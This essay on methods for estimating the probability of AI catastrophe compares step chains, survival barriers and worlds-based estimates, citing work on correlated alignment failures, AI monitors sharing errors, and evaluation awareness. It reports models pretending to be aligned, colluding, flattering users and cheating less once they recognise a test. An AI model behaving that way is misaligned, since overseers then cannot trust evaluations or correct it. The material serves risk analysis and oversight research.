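He knows about the multiple-stage fallacy and says he avoided it by conditioning each number on the earlier safeguards having failed. He also sees a difference from the Silver case. Once Trump had won the early stages, he was very likely to win the later ones, but a misaligned AI doesn't make human extinction anything like certain.

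Harms answers that calling a number conditional doesn't make it conditional. He objects particularly to the blogger's use of the "outside view" on each step, which means judging it by general experience instead of by its details. By that method, someone could give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which sounds modest for any single year. Multiplied together, those chances imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. The method gives an alarming answer here because the steps are conditions for survival.

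The blogger gives both ordinary training and the better methods a 70% chance of making AI safe. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he expected, so the better methods should then have less than a 70% chance. Lowering that figure and the 60% for a shutdown to 50% each would double the total to 5.4%, and lowering both to 30% would bring it to 10.6%. But as long as he gives ordinary training a 70% chance of success, revising the later stages cannot raise the total above 27%.

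Harms also lists routes that the chain leaves out. People might use an obedient AI to commit mass murder, and the blogger gives misuse an 8% chance, about three times his 2.6% for the whole chain. One rogue system might threaten humanity even if most others were safe, or people might lose power gradually through competition. It is reasonable to describe the 2.6% as the blogger's estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI, but it would be a mistake to quote it as his estimate of all catastrophic risk from AI.

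The larger disagreement is about the 70% for ordinary training. The blogger defends that figure by arguing that AI models trained on human approval have turned out friendly. Harms thinks they only look friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm, and he gives examples of chatbots that were hostile or flattered their users. He argues that training on approval rewards an AI for telling people what they want to hear. He later added a note that the blogger may have meant a broader set of training methods than the one he had criticized, in which case much of that criticism would not apply.

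## Does counting barriers instead of steps avoid the problem?

Counting barriers doesn't avoid the problem, because a barrier-based estimate is also a product of dependent probabilities. The forecaster lists what could prevent a catastrophe and multiplies the probabilities that each barrier fails. Failures can share causes just as steps can, so each probability must be conditional on the earlier barriers having failed. The two methods differ in the kind of possibility a forecaster is likely to leave out.

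### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a simple argument: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. The three philosophers then look for "survival stories" in which one of these premises is false, and discuss four:

- **Technical plateau (T):** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
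- **Cultural plateau (C):** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment (A):** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight (O):** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of these is enough for survival, whereas every condition had to hold in the survival chain Soares suggested. The period is a few thousand years, and "destruction" covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover AI that governs the world but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom.

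The formula is the chain rule, with failed barriers as the premises:

P(destruction) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate counting barriers with five imaginary forecasters. Each forecaster gives every barrier a percentage chance of working if the barriers before it have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
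|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, which is 99.99% for the strong optimist and about 34% for the pessimist.

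Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must also give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of success to keep the risk below 5%, which they consider a strong position. But it seems much weaker when each barrier is considered separately, since giving each plateau about 55% produces the 80%, and giving alignment and oversight 50% each produces the 75%.

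The way someone divides the question can still change the answer. A cautious person who assigns 50% to every barrier gets 6.25% from four barriers and 0.4% from eight. Soares made the same objection to lists of steps, and counting barriers instead doesn't resolve it.

### Are the barriers independent?

The formula allows any amount of dependence. But Cappelen and colleagues claim in their introduction that the challenges to each survival story are "structurally independent" of the challenges to the others. Their discussion contradicts this.

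They later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Both have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, even though the people and tools involved are fallible. Conflict between humans and AI over resources and control also threatens both, because it gives AI a reason to harm people and makes AI harder to restrain.

Competition between developers also appears in three of the four discussions. It makes a ban hard to agree on. If developers built an AI that ignored humanity, they would go back to work on one they could profit from. If they built a safe AI, they would keep trying to make it more powerful. So if competition has already defeated a ban, alignment and oversight are probably less likely to succeed too. If competition affected these three barriers as strongly as the difficulty of alignment affected the premises in the hard-or-easy example, all three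 would fail together about twice as often as they would if they were independent.

In other cases, the success of one barrier makes another more likely to fail. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI that could have destroyed a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They also suggest that trying to dominate AI could turn it against people, in which case strict oversight would make alignment harder. Links like these make it less likely that all the barriers fail together, though nobody knows how strong the links are. Accidents don't always lead to bans, for instance. Cars kill over a million people a year, and no country has banned them.

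Independence also matters within the oversight barrier. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks add up over thousands of years unless they are perfectly correlated. If AI had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and the years were independent, the total risk over 3,000 years would be 95%. If the same unknown fact decided the outcome in every year, the total would stay at 0.1%. This part of the argument is disjunctive because one bad year is enough, so assuming independence makes the risk look too high.

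### Grossi's correction

Marco Grossi, in *What are the odds?*, argues that even a person with no idea how well the barriers work should give a figure above 6.25%. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, and that only works if the overseeing AI is itself aligned. Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives each half of the original 50%. If alignment has failed, only the second half is left. Oversight then has a 25% chance of working and a 75% chance of failing:

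0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, banning research into dangerous AI, which can't help once a ban has failed. Dividing the 50% three ways leaves 16.7% for methods that need neither alignment nor a ban, and the risk rises to about 10.4%. The first correction raises the estimate by 50%. Grossi's figure of roughly 33% is the increase as a share of the new estimate.

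He is right that oversight is less likely to work once alignment has failed. But the size of his correction depends on how he divides the options. He relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to options when there is no reason to favor any of them, and he admits in a footnote that it is controversial. One well-known difficulty is that its answer changes with the list of options:

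| Equally likely kinds of oversight | Kinds that still work after the other barriers fail | Chance that oversight works | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 37.5% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 16.7% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 5% | 11.9% |

No division can raise the result above 12.5%, the chance that the first three barriers all fail. Grossi's second division is also hard to justify, because a ban that prevents powerful AI is not a way of overseeing powerful AI that already exists.

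Grossi's first division assumes that no AI can help with oversight if alignment has failed. That is too strong, since developers might lose control of their most powerful systems and still have weaker ones they can trust as monitors. The 50% in the original formula is also already conditional on alignment having failed, so someone who has considered that situation and still believes 50% doesn't need to correct it. Grossi's correction applies to someone who chose 50% out of ignorance, without considering that situation.

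Grossi also points out that a failed attempt at a ban could weaken later barriers. After a frightening accident, governments might cut funding for AI research. If AI became extremely powerful anyway, largely by improving itself, people would understand it less well and their methods of control would be out of date. He thinks the model doesn't really represent this case. The model can represent it, but only if the forecaster remembers that "no ban" includes worlds where people tried to impose a ban and failed.

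### The replies, and a possible bracket

Cappelen and colleagues answered four commentaries in *Responses to Critics*. Grossi's isn't among them.

Most of the exchange concerns how likely particular barriers are to work. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction, since countries with conflicting goals coexist. He adds that an AI might want some power without being willing to do anything to get it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because they are comparably strong, which humans and a far more powerful AI would not be. They also say that their argument doesn't require alignment to be very unlikely, so each objection to alignment only has to lower its probability by a few percentage points.

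Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that unrest over lost jobs could lead to a ban, so rapid automation might make humanity safer. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because such unrest has mostly delayed new technology, and rapid automation would also make AI harder to remove from the economy. They concede to Kate Vredenburgh that their definition of destruction leaves out a future in which people survive for a long time in misery.

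In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung objects to the method itself because a list of barriers may omit a way for humanity to survive, which makes the risk estimate too high. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which any system that tried to take over might be stopped by the others. Listing steps can make the estimate too low, because the list may omit a route to catastrophe. Dung therefore proposes using both methods, with the barriers giving an upper bound on the risk and the steps a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

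Dung thinks that adding a category for "other survival stories" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of something they haven't thought of. Grossi shows that the result also depends heavily on how many stories the category contains. Giving the whole category a 50% chance of success cuts the moderate optimist's risk estimate from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it turned out to contain four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the estimate would fall to 0.4%.

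Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is "in principle" an upper bound, and they would gladly add Dung's example as a fifth story. But they doubt they have missed much. They compare the task to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons the friend might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The comparison is weak because we know those reasons from experience, and we have no experience of a civilization living through the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

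For Dung's bracket to hold, the conditional probabilities must also be correct. If a forecaster ignores correlation, the upper bound can be too low. The earlier alignment example can serve as a list of three barriers: developers make AI safe, tests catch any problem, or corrections fix it. All three fail 26% of the time, but a forecaster who assumes independence gets 12.5%. If the forecaster also missed a fourth barrier, which would save humanity in half of the futures where the other three fail, the true risk is 13%. The correct product of 26% is still an upper bound, but the forecaster's 12.5% is too low, even though omitting a barrier raises the estimate.

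The lower bound fails if the forecaster overestimates the probabilities of the steps, as can happen when some steps make others less likely. Both bounds must also refer to the same event. Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% don't bound the same probability, because Carlsmith's figure is for disempowerment by 2070, while the other covers thousands of years and excludes some losses of control. The figures also come from different forecasters, since the moderate optimist is a hypothetical person.

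Dung's consistency test is still useful for a single forecaster. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith's 5% can hardly accept the strong optimist's 0.01%, which covers a far longer period. But passing the test proves little, because a wide range can contain almost any estimate.

### Seven safety techniques and what could defeat them

The alignment barrier has layers of its own, because developers can combine several techniques and hope that at least one works. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection from combining techniques depends on how correlated their failures are. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

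To find out which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai examined seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favors the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
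- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into parts that AI can do, then trains a better AI on the results, and repeats.

They then asked which techniques each of seven conditions could defeat:

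| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| AI generalizes from its alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |
| AI learns early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
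| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers won't accept the extra cost or weaker performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so using all three may give much less protection than three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since dangerous generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both. But Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that developers have trained through debate, and some of the techniques may be incompatible.

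The classification rests on Dung and Mai's judgments, which they call highly exploratory. They aren't sure whether debate would cost too much, or whether Scientist AI is vulnerable to collusion. Their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they warn in the text that it may be prone to both. They don't estimate how likely each condition is, or how often a technique would fail if the condition occurred, so we can't calculate a correlation from the table.

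Suppose each safety technique fails 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from a shared condition that defeats every technique at once. The other failures are independent. Three techniques then all fail together about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if all failures were independent, and ten techniques do barely better than three. Engineers call these shared failures common-cause failures, and adding more techniques can't reduce the risk below their probability.

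For the same reason, Dung and Mai argue that research should often favor a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. Suppose developers already use a technique that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second technique that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the risk at 10%, while adding an independent technique that fails 30% of the time lowers it to 3%.

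### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Shared weaknesses also matter for oversight, because developers increasingly use one AI to check another. Researchers can measure some of this dependence by comparing the mistakes of different models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

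Random guessing is a low standard, since people who had never met would also tend to choose the same tempting wrong answer. The measure also covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model's failure coincides with another's. It is still relevant to oversight. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

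*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Nine models judged answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct ones, and each gave higher scores to models that resembled it. One judge rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another company as 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the small model had scored 41% and the larger one 51%. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

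The models in both studies are now old. A more recent paper, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and unbiased, averaging their forecasts cuts the expected squared error by two thirds when their errors are independent, but by only about 15% when the correlation is 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from different questions, so the size of the difference between models and humans is uncertain.

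None of these studies measured whether models would miss the same dangerous behavior, but their results make it unsafe to assume that a second AI monitor from another company is an independent layer of protection.

### When a model recognizes a test

Another possible common cause is that a model may recognize when someone is testing it. If it then behaves better than usual, a pre-release evaluation, an audit and a trial of a monitoring system could all give false reassurance at once.

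The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. This is evidence that different safeguards are getting worse over the same period, but it doesn't establish that they would fail on the same occasion, which is what the joint probability depends on.

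Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

The direction isn't obvious. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose moved its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other.

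*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the more worrying effect, from a small experiment. When Claude Fable 5.2 was told that a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same notice barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, because the experiment took only a couple of days and the change came from one artificial environment. It fits Hsu and Arnesen's result, since the notice revealed that the task was a test and also hinted at what it measured.

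The last two barriers in *AI Survival Stories*, alignment and oversight, would be linked if AI systems could recognize when they are being tested. If alignment has failed and developers have released the system anyway, one likely explanation is that it passed their tests. Misaligned systems that can recognize tests are the most likely to pass them, so a forecaster estimating the chance that oversight works should give extra weight to the possibility that the released system has this ability.

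## What changes if one reasons over kinds of world?

A forecaster using a chain of steps or a list of barriers has to remember the causes that connect the items. A *worlds-based estimate* starts with those causes. The forecaster divides the future into kinds of world, such as ones where alignment is hard and ones where it is easy, and judges how likely each kind is. The forecaster then estimates the risk of catastrophe in each and averages those risks, weighted by likelihood.

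The formula is the *law of total probability*. For worlds W₁, W₂ and so on up to Wₙ:

P(catastrophe) = P(W₁) × P(catastrophe|W₁) + P(W₂) × P(catastrophe|W₂) + … + P(Wₙ) × P(catastrophe|Wₙ)

The worlds must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to 100%. Each product in the formula is the probability of a world times the probability of catastrophe in that world. We can add the products because no future belongs to two worlds.

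### An example with four worlds

Suppose a forecaster considers two causes: whether powerful AI arrives soon (short timelines) or late (long timelines), and whether alignment is hard or easy.

| World | Weight | Risk of catastrophe | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, hard alignment | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Short timelines, easy alignment | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Long timelines, hard alignment | 20% | 20% | 4% |
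| Long timelines, easy alignment | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 21.6% |

A chain gives the same total. Say that a catastrophe requires two steps: developers release an unsafe AI, and people then fail to stop it. Here is how 1,000 futures might divide up:

| World | Futures | Developers release an unsafe AI | People fail to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hard | 300 | 240 | 150 |
| Short, easy | 200 | 50 | 20 |
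| Long, hard | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Long, easy | 300 | 30 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 420 | 216 |

The worlds-based estimate is the sum of the last column. The chain uses the bottom row, where developers release an unsafe AI in 420 of 1,000 futures (42%) and people fail to stop it in 216 of those 420 (51.4%). Multiplying 42% by 51.4% gives 21.6%, the same as the worlds-based estimate.

The chain is easier to get wrong. In the four worlds, people fail to stop an unsafe AI 62.5%, 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. A forecaster who averages these with the original weights gets about 41% for the second step, and the product falls to 17.1%. This is too low because the release of an unsafe AI is evidence about which world is the actual one. The world with short timelines and hard alignment makes up 30% of all futures, but 57% of those in which developers release an unsafe AI.

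Someone using the worlds-based method can make a similar mistake with the weights. Short timelines and hard alignment each have a 50% chance in this example, but they tend to occur together. Treating them as independent would give every world a weight of 25%, and the total would be 20.5%.

That error is only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the mistake in the chain. Once the forecaster has named the causes, the risks, which run from 2% to 50%, already reflect most of the dependence. The weights only have to capture how the causes are related. The total would range from 15% if short timelines and hard alignment never came together to 26% if they always did. The relationship between the causes matters more when a catastrophe needs both of them. If the risk were 50% in the worst world and zero in the others, the correct total would be 15%, and equal weights would give 12.5%.

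### The plans in *AI 2040*

Estimates of this kind accompany *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting nonprofit, published in July 2026. The scenario recommends that the US and China slow AI development together, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. It also describes what else the US might do.

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated the chance that humanity would avoid a takeover by misaligned AI under most of these plans, if someone attempted them from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) compares his figures with the odds that five of the authors gave to each plan happening. The table converts Lifland's figures into risks of takeover.

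| Plan | What happens | Risk of AI takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down under a deal that both can verify | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI program and uses the extra time for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company slows down somewhat by its own choice | 60% | 10–20% |
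| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% |

Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier AI development, falls under "other" and has no risk in the comparison. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

The odds are ranges across authors, so they don't give a single average risk. But if these five plans were the only possibilities, any weights within the ranges that add up to 100% would put the average between 56% and 65%. This combines one person's risks with several people's odds, so it isn't anybody's forecast. Still, the authors could disagree quite a lot about politics without changing the average much, because four of the five plans have risks of 50% or more.

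Their disagreement about the risk within each world matters more. Daniel Kokotajlo, the nonprofit's executive director, gives Plan D a 30% chance, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, gives it 28%. But under somewhat looser assumptions about what the plan involves, Kokotajlo puts the takeover risk in that world at 90% and Greenblatt at 45%. Plan D therefore adds 27 percentage points to Kokotajlo's total risk and about 13 to Greenblatt's. For Plan C, Greenblatt puts the risk at about 20%, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author, put it at roughly 70%.

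All these figures are far above Carlsmith's 5%, partly because the scenario assumes that AI capable of a takeover is coming soon.

### Missing and overlapping worlds

The plans leave out the world in which AI makes only modest progress. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, admits in his essay *Introducing Plan A* that if we are on track for only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, "then I'm wrong about everything". *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, which collects responses to the scenario, describes doubt that superintelligence is coming soon as the strongest and loudest objection.

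Adding the missing world can change the answer considerably. Suppose the five plans have an average risk of 60%. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance to a world of modest progress, where the risk is 1%, gets a total risk of about 42%.

Leaving out a kind of world makes the estimate too high if that world is safer than the average of the others, and too low if it is more dangerous. Leaving out a route or a barrier shifts the estimate in only one direction. In a summer 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he doesn't claim that his team has thought of every possible plan. Adding a category for all other worlds wouldn't fully solve the problem, for the reason Dung gave about barriers.

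Worlds can also overlap. Kokotajlo explains that the US might fall back on Plan B, C or D after trying to negotiate. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. A forecaster can count such a future under either Plan A or Plan S, as long as they use the same choice for the weight and the risk. Counting it under both would count its risk twice.

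The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About four ended with an international shutdown in force, a secret national project still running on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI hiding on the internet. That future would be hard to assign to a single plan.

### Are the weights easier to judge than steps?

There is little reason to think that reasoning over kinds of world avoids errors in conditional probabilities. A 30% weight on a world with short timelines and hard alignment, for example, is the product of a 50% chance of short timelines and a 60% chance of hard alignment given short timelines. A forecaster can misjudge that 60% in the same ways as any other conditional probability.

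The odds for Plan A show how unsettled such weights can be. The authors' figures in Hamamoto's table range from 3% to 15%, while the summary of the 80,000 Hours interview gives a range of 5–20%. Kokotajlo had changed his estimate by the time he spoke to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, on August 3, less than a month after *AI 2040* came out. With Lifland's risks, moving 10 percentage points of weight from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total risk by 4.7 points.

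If someone weights the worlds equally because they have no idea how likely each one is, the answer depends on how finely they divide the worlds, as with Grossi's kinds of oversight. In the four-world example, suppose we split the most dangerous world into one with intense competition, where the risk is 60%, and one without it, where the risk is 30%. If their weights are 20% and 10%, they contribute 12% and 3%, for the same total of 15% as before. Splitting a world never changes a correct estimate. But equal weights give a total risk of 20.5% with the original four worlds and 24.4% with these five. If we had instead split the safest world into three kinds, each with a 2% risk, equal weights would have given 14.3%.

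There is no standard way to divide the worlds either. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, divides them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI. It describes five scenarios with two endings each. It doesn't divide them by how difficult alignment is, so anyone assigning risks to the scenarios would have to average over that difficulty.

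A vivid story can also distort the weights. *AI 2040* describes Plan A in detail, down to the US building data centers in Mongolia and China building them in Canada. If some kind of slowdown deal has a 10% chance and the story adds five details that each have a 50% chance, the whole story has about a 0.3% chance. Readers may give Plan A too much weight if they find the story convincing, or too little if the details put them off. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, says his first reaction was that "too many low probability things" had to go right, though he came to think this showed how hard the problem is.

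The story can also make the world look too safe. It ends with humanity handing power to AI that it has good reason to trust, but Lifland still puts the takeover risk under Plan A at 28% and the chance of a great future at only 42%. The risk for a world should be an average over all the ways it could go, including those the story leaves out.

### Dependence within a world

Specifying a kind of world fixes some causes but leaves others open. The plans in *AI 2040* differ in what governments and companies do, so each plan still includes futures where alignment is hard and futures where it is easy. In the exercises that began with an AI race, the result depended heavily on whether the person playing the AI systems decided the systems were aligned. When they weren't, the game often ended in a takeover. Because these were people's decisions in a game, they aren't evidence of how often real AI would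 be misaligned, but they show how much outcomes can vary within one kind of world.

This does no harm if the forecaster estimates the risk in each world directly and correctly, but it matters if they calculate that risk by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. The steps within Plan D would still all depend on how hard alignment is, as in the earlier hard-or-easy example.

The forecaster can deal with this by splitting Plan D into two worlds, but the number of worlds grows quickly. Four causes with two possibilities each make 16 worlds, and few people could give thoughtful weights and risks for all of them. The forecaster would probably do better to divide the future by the two or three causes that change the risk most, and to condition carefully within each world.

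### Asking which end states are safe

A world where no catastrophe has happened yet may still be dangerous. In a related objection to Carlsmith's report, Lifland argued that asking how a catastrophe would come about leads people to underestimate the risk, and that they should also ask which safe end states humanity could reach. He compared these states to win conditions in a board game, positions from which a player can be fairly confident of winning. One such state might be a world where the main developers have agreed to slow down and use safe, more limited AI systems to watch for dangerous ones.

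Lifland's main reason is the number of people who might build such systems. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture a particular AI system, or set of systems, taking power. But lasting safety requires that nobody deploys a system that does so. Suppose 20 developers each have a 3% chance of deploying one. A reader who pictures a single developer will think of 3%, but the chance that at least one developer deploys such a system is 46% if their chances are independent. The true figure would be lower if the developers tend to make the same mistakes, though it couldn't be below 3%.

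Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would be too broad for his report, because it would have to include people misusing safe AI, disappointing futures without any obvious catastrophe, and risks that have nothing to do with AI. He agreed that his report could have said more about the need to reach a state where no one deploys AI that disempowers humanity. Lifland accepted that his approach might make the project harder, but maintained that we need to know which states would be stable enough to prevent even the obvious catastrophes.

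His own probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%, six times Carlsmith's answer. So someone who is aware of the problem can still reach a high estimate using a list of steps.

The same question about end states helps explain why *AI 2040* recommends Plan A over a complete halt, Plan S. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S but argues that even a well-implemented halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another race. Alexander points out that New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years. The risk in a Plan S world therefore has to include the risk from whatever follows the halt. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that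 if he became convinced that such deals could last for decades, that would be a strong argument for something like Plan S.

### Choosing a policy

An average risk may not show that different worlds call for different policies. Suppose there is a 37.5% chance of a dangerous world with a 50% risk, and a 62.5% chance of a safer world with a 2% risk. The average risk is 20%. Suppose also that slowing AI development would lower the risk to 30% in the dangerous world but raise it to 4% in the safer one. Slowing down looks worthwhile because it reduces the average to 13.75%, even though it doubles the risk in the more likely world. With these risks, it would reduce the average as long as the dangerous world had more than about a 9% chance. If we could find out which world we were in before deciding, we could slow development only in the dangerous one, and the average would fall to 12.5%.

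A policy that helps in one world might do harm in another. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a warning from the researcher Tom Davidson about letting the world's supply of AI chips grow during a slowdown. If the slowdown deal collapsed, the extra computing power would make the race that followed faster. Davidson thinks this could make things much worse in a world where AI would otherwise have improved gradually, with a 10% risk of extinction. The reviewer doubts that speed is such an important cause of risk, and expects people to have learned more about alignment by the time the race began. The AI Futures Project responds to the concern by proposing that the new data centers be made easy to destroy if the deal breaks down.

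Comparing worlds with and without a policy can give the wrong estimate of the policy's effect. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that governments slow AI development 30% of the time if alignment is hard but only 10% if it is easy, because hard problems produce more warnings. Slowing down halves the risk in both cases, from 60% to 30% if alignment is hard and from 10% to 5% if it is easy. The average risk is then 24% in worlds where governments slow down and 32% in worlds where they don't. Someone comparing those two figures would conclude that slowing down removes only a quarter of the risk, when it removes half.

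Lifland's figures assume that someone attempts each plan, which is the right assumption for comparing policies. For a forecast, we need the risk in the worlds where governments or companies actually choose a given plan, and in those worlds they may have seen frightening evidence.

Takeover is also only one of the dangers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, lists misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in alongside loss of control. Lifland gives Plan B a lower takeover risk than Plan D, but its sabotage of China's AI program could start a war. Similarly, Alexander argues that delay lowers the risk from AI but leaves more time for nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have helped to prevent.

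*We need breadth first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for plans that still work when some of their conditions fail. It calls Barnett and Scher's plan the broadest published so far, because it considers four possible futures and how each might turn out well. The benefit of breadth depends on correlation, as it does when safety techniques are combined. If the conditions always hold or fail together, a plan that needs only one of them is no more likely to work than one that needs them all.

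## What does uncertainty about each probability do to the product?

A forecaster who assigns 40% to a step is rarely sure that 40% is right. This *parameter uncertainty* spreads out the possible values of the product. It doesn't change the average of those values if the uncertainties about different steps are independent, but it raises the average if one unknown fact would push all the probabilities up or down together.

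The best-known study of this effect is about aliens, and one essay has since applied its method to AI risk.

### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake devised an equation to estimate N, the number of civilizations in our galaxy that we could detect:

N = (stars formed per year) × (fraction of stars with planets) × (habitable planets per star with planets) × (fraction of those where life begins) × (fraction of those where life becomes intelligent) × (fraction of intelligent civilizations we could detect) × (years such a civilization lasts)

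Most people who use the equation enter one best guess for each factor, and 64% of the published answers are above 100 civilizations. The *Fermi paradox* is the contrast between such estimates and the lack of any detected sign of other civilizations.

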